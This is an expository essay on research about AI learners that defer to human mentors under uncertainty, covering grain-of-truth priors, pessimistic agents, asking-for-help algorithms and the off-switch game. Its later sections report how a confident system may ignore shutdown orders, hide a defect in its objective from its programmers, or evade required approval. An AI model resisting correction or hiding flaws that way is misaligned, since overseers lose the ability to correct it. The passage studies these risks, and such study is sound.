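In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the realizability assumption by letting the best available hypothesis be somewhat inaccurate, and found that learning can become substantially slower even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if every hypothesis is linear. If each extra dimension doubled the number, a concept with 30 dimensions could take a billion labels.

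Jessica Taylor gave a plain reason to expect realizability to fail in MIRI's 2016 talk: a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system, and the actual universe won't. She suggested replacing the assumption with a condition called a grain of truth:

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k, for every f

Here f is one labeling of all possible cases, Q is the learner's prior, P is the unknown prior it ought to have, and k is a fixed number. Q can be badly wrong, but it can't assign near-zero probability to any labeling that has substantial probability under P.

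The condition limits how far the learner can underestimate a risk. Before it sees any labels, the learner can estimate the probability that a given way of behaving will end in a serious mistake. If that probability is q under Q, it is at most k × q under P. With k = 1,000, a learner that wants to keep the true risk below 1% must keep its own estimate below 0.001%. Taylor said that initial results were promising for some tasks, though the work was unfinished. The condition still fails if Q gives zero probability to a labeling that is possible under P, as when a learner has never considered that people abroad might count.

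### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different approach to mistakes that nobody has thought of. Their agent sees rewards, has many possible models of the world, and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
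2. It judges each possible course of action by the worst result it would have in any of those models, and picks the course whose worst result is best.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and estimates how well the mentor would do there.
4. It defers if the mentor would do better than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every course of action has a worst case of zero.

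Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also proved a safety result. For an event that has never happened, the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world, and c is its prior probability for a modified copy of that model, divided by w. The copy is identical to the true model until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever.

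Until the event happens, the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can make it less plausible relative to the true model. The copy is similar to "grue". Most learners need to ignore such hypotheses to get anything done, but this agent uses them for protection. As long as the copy is among the models it keeps, the worst case for causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers. It doesn't have to know that the event is bad, and nobody has to describe the event to it. For example, an agent that had never seen anyone fill a city with smiling animatronic figures would leave that decision to its mentor.

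The protection can require extreme pessimism. If w and c are both one in a thousand, β = 99% gives a bound of 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to 1%, β has to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can become much larger if the mentor makes the decisions at first and the agent learns from watching.

The result also requires the true model of the world to be among the agent's models, which is the realizability assumption again. Cohen and Hutter can make this plausible by including every model that a computer could run, but the calculations are then intractable. The result covers only events that a program with limited time and memory could recognize from the agent's actions and observations. The agent also treats unprecedented good events the same way as bad ones, so it leaves the mentor to try anything really new.

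### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try every action to see what works. This approach fails when a mistake can be catastrophic, meaning irreparable. If one untried action leads to permanent success and another to permanent failure, the learner can only guess between them unless it has another source of information. Benjamin Plaut and several co-authors have studied what changes when the learner can ask a mentor.

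*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides a line of possible inputs into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so the learner can't infer anything about one section from an answer about another.

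Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks about 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about 450,000 rounds wrong. In the construction, each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Yet the learner has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe through all million rounds, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

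The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if catastrophes were impossible. This is a form of realizability, though it concerns what the mentor would do and not how the world works. The other is local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, and L is a constant. If the mentor has shown what to do in situation x′, doing the same in a similar situation x is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

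The algorithm adds a safeguard to an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action. Before taking the predicted action, it finds the most similar past situation in which it queried the mentor and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it queries the mentor again. It also queries at random now and then to improve its predictions. The learner makes few mistakes, and the safeguard limits the harm from each. As runs get longer, the share of rounds with a query and the total extra risk compared with the mentor both fall to zero.

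*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions change the situations they face later. The agent must now earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and it never gets to start over. It doesn't see the rewards and learns only from what the mentor does, so the result is more relevant to learning values than one that assumes a correct reward signal. The agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's but isn't guaranteed to exceed it, so the agent may also learn the mentor's faults.

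The number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows what share of rounds this would be if all the constant factors were 1.

| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, in a million rounds | In a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

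Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that initial training data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

A deeper difficulty is that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly. The guarantee turns detecting ambiguity into detecting unfamiliar situations, and the two are the same only if the distance measure reflects the differences that matter. A burrito with a tiny robot inside has to count as far from an ordinary burrito, and a tank under cloud as far from empty woods under cloud. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as almost the same. The agent needs a distance that takes the relevant features into account, though it doesn't need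 an explicit list of them. The earlier attempts to rank neglected dimensions show how hard such a distance is to get.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. It therefore explores only within a trusted region around that situation and stops acting wherever it has enough evidence that acting does harm.

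Liaw and Plaut proved that this works if the situations keep coming from one fixed source, though the bound again gets much worse with more dimensions. They also proved that caution is necessary, since an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no strategy can guarantee good results, and the agent does best to abstain every time. The agent learns what acting would have done only by acting and receiving the reward, so for a value concept somebody would still have to judge whether the result was good.

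### Deference that runs out

The algorithms of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and his co-authors ask for help less and less often, which their designers count as a success. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this a danger and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A learner that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it believes it has learned all that people can tell it.

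The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed in 2017, shows how this happens. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the plan's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know. If the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, then waiting is better than the robot's best alternative by

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

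This is never negative, so the robot has no reason to prevent the person from switching it off. But it is zero if the robot is certain of the sign of U. Even a small drawback to waiting will then make the robot go ahead.

The person's mistakes can be such a drawback. Suppose a plan is worth 1 unit to the home country but does 1,000 units of harm if people abroad count. The person always stops the plan when it is harmful, but also stops 1 harmless plan in 100 by mistake. Waiting is then better only if the robot thinks there is more than about a 0.001% chance that people abroad count. Below that, it will treat an order to stop as more likely to be an error than a correction.

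The robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. If it is unsure whether people abroad count but expects no human answer to change its beliefs, it gains nothing by asking and will choose the plan that looks best on average over its remaining hypotheses.

One reply is that this is harmless if the learner has learned the right concept, since it would then do what people want anyway. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper and of Plaut's papers on asking for help, has argued that designers should give such a machine a prior broad enough not to rule out people's real preferences. The reply therefore depends on realizability. In 2018, Ryan Carey described cases in which an error in the robot's prior, or in its model of the person, led it to ignore an order to shut down. A learner that is confident but wrong stops deferring when a correction would help most.

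Cohen and Hutter's safety result suggests a second reply. Their agent asks for help less often over time, but with high probability it stays cautious about unprecedented events for its whole lifetime, because ordinary experience is no evidence against a model in which such an event is disastrous. This wouldn't help with harm that has already happened once or that looks like ordinary behavior. For example, an agent whose plans have always neglected people abroad could keep neglecting them, because doing so would not be unprecedented.

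A third reply is to make deference independent of what the learner believes. Designers could require approval for certain actions or have people check decisions at random, however sure the system is. A system that accepts such correction is called corrigible. But a capable system may have a reason to get around the requirement. Taylor and colleagues note that if a learner knows its programmers would repair a defect in its objective, it has an incentive to hide the defect, because its current objective is less likely to be achieved if they change it. A fixed requirement therefore works only if the system is too limited to evade it or has no incentive to, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that a highly capable system won't evade it.

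### Asking too often

A system that defers about everything is safe but useless, and some of the systems with guarantees above come close to that. With 100 dimensions, the agent in the table asks a person in at least nine rounds out of ten. Khani and colleagues' system declined to give a complete translation for about two questions in five, though its task was far simpler than learning values. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

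Needless questions can also make the important ones less useful. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless plans may approve the next one without reading it. The penalty c in the deferral rule should therefore include both the time it takes to reply and the effect of each question on the quality of later answers. Liaw and Plaut also point out that giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows.

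Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Suppose a learner has a million hypotheses, one of which is right, and is told when it makes a mistake. Whenever the hypotheses disagree, it goes with the majority if the minority has fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and otherwise it asks. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so it asks at most 1,000 questions before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and from then on the learner asks every time they disagree. It needs fewer than 2,000 questions in all, whereas a learner that is not allowed any mistakes could need 999,999.

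This is a good tradeoff if the mistake is a misfiled photograph, but a terrible one if it is a war. A sensible system would guess where people can easily correct its mistakes and follow a stricter standard where they can't. But it shouldn't use its half-learned value concept to decide which mistakes are easy to correct. If that concept counts only the people of one country, the learner will class a plan that ruins another country as a minor mistake, and will guess. Its designers could instead require it to ask before any action that is physically hard to undo, whoever the action affects. It would then ask before some harmless actions, such as felling a dead tree, but also before flooding a valley across the border.
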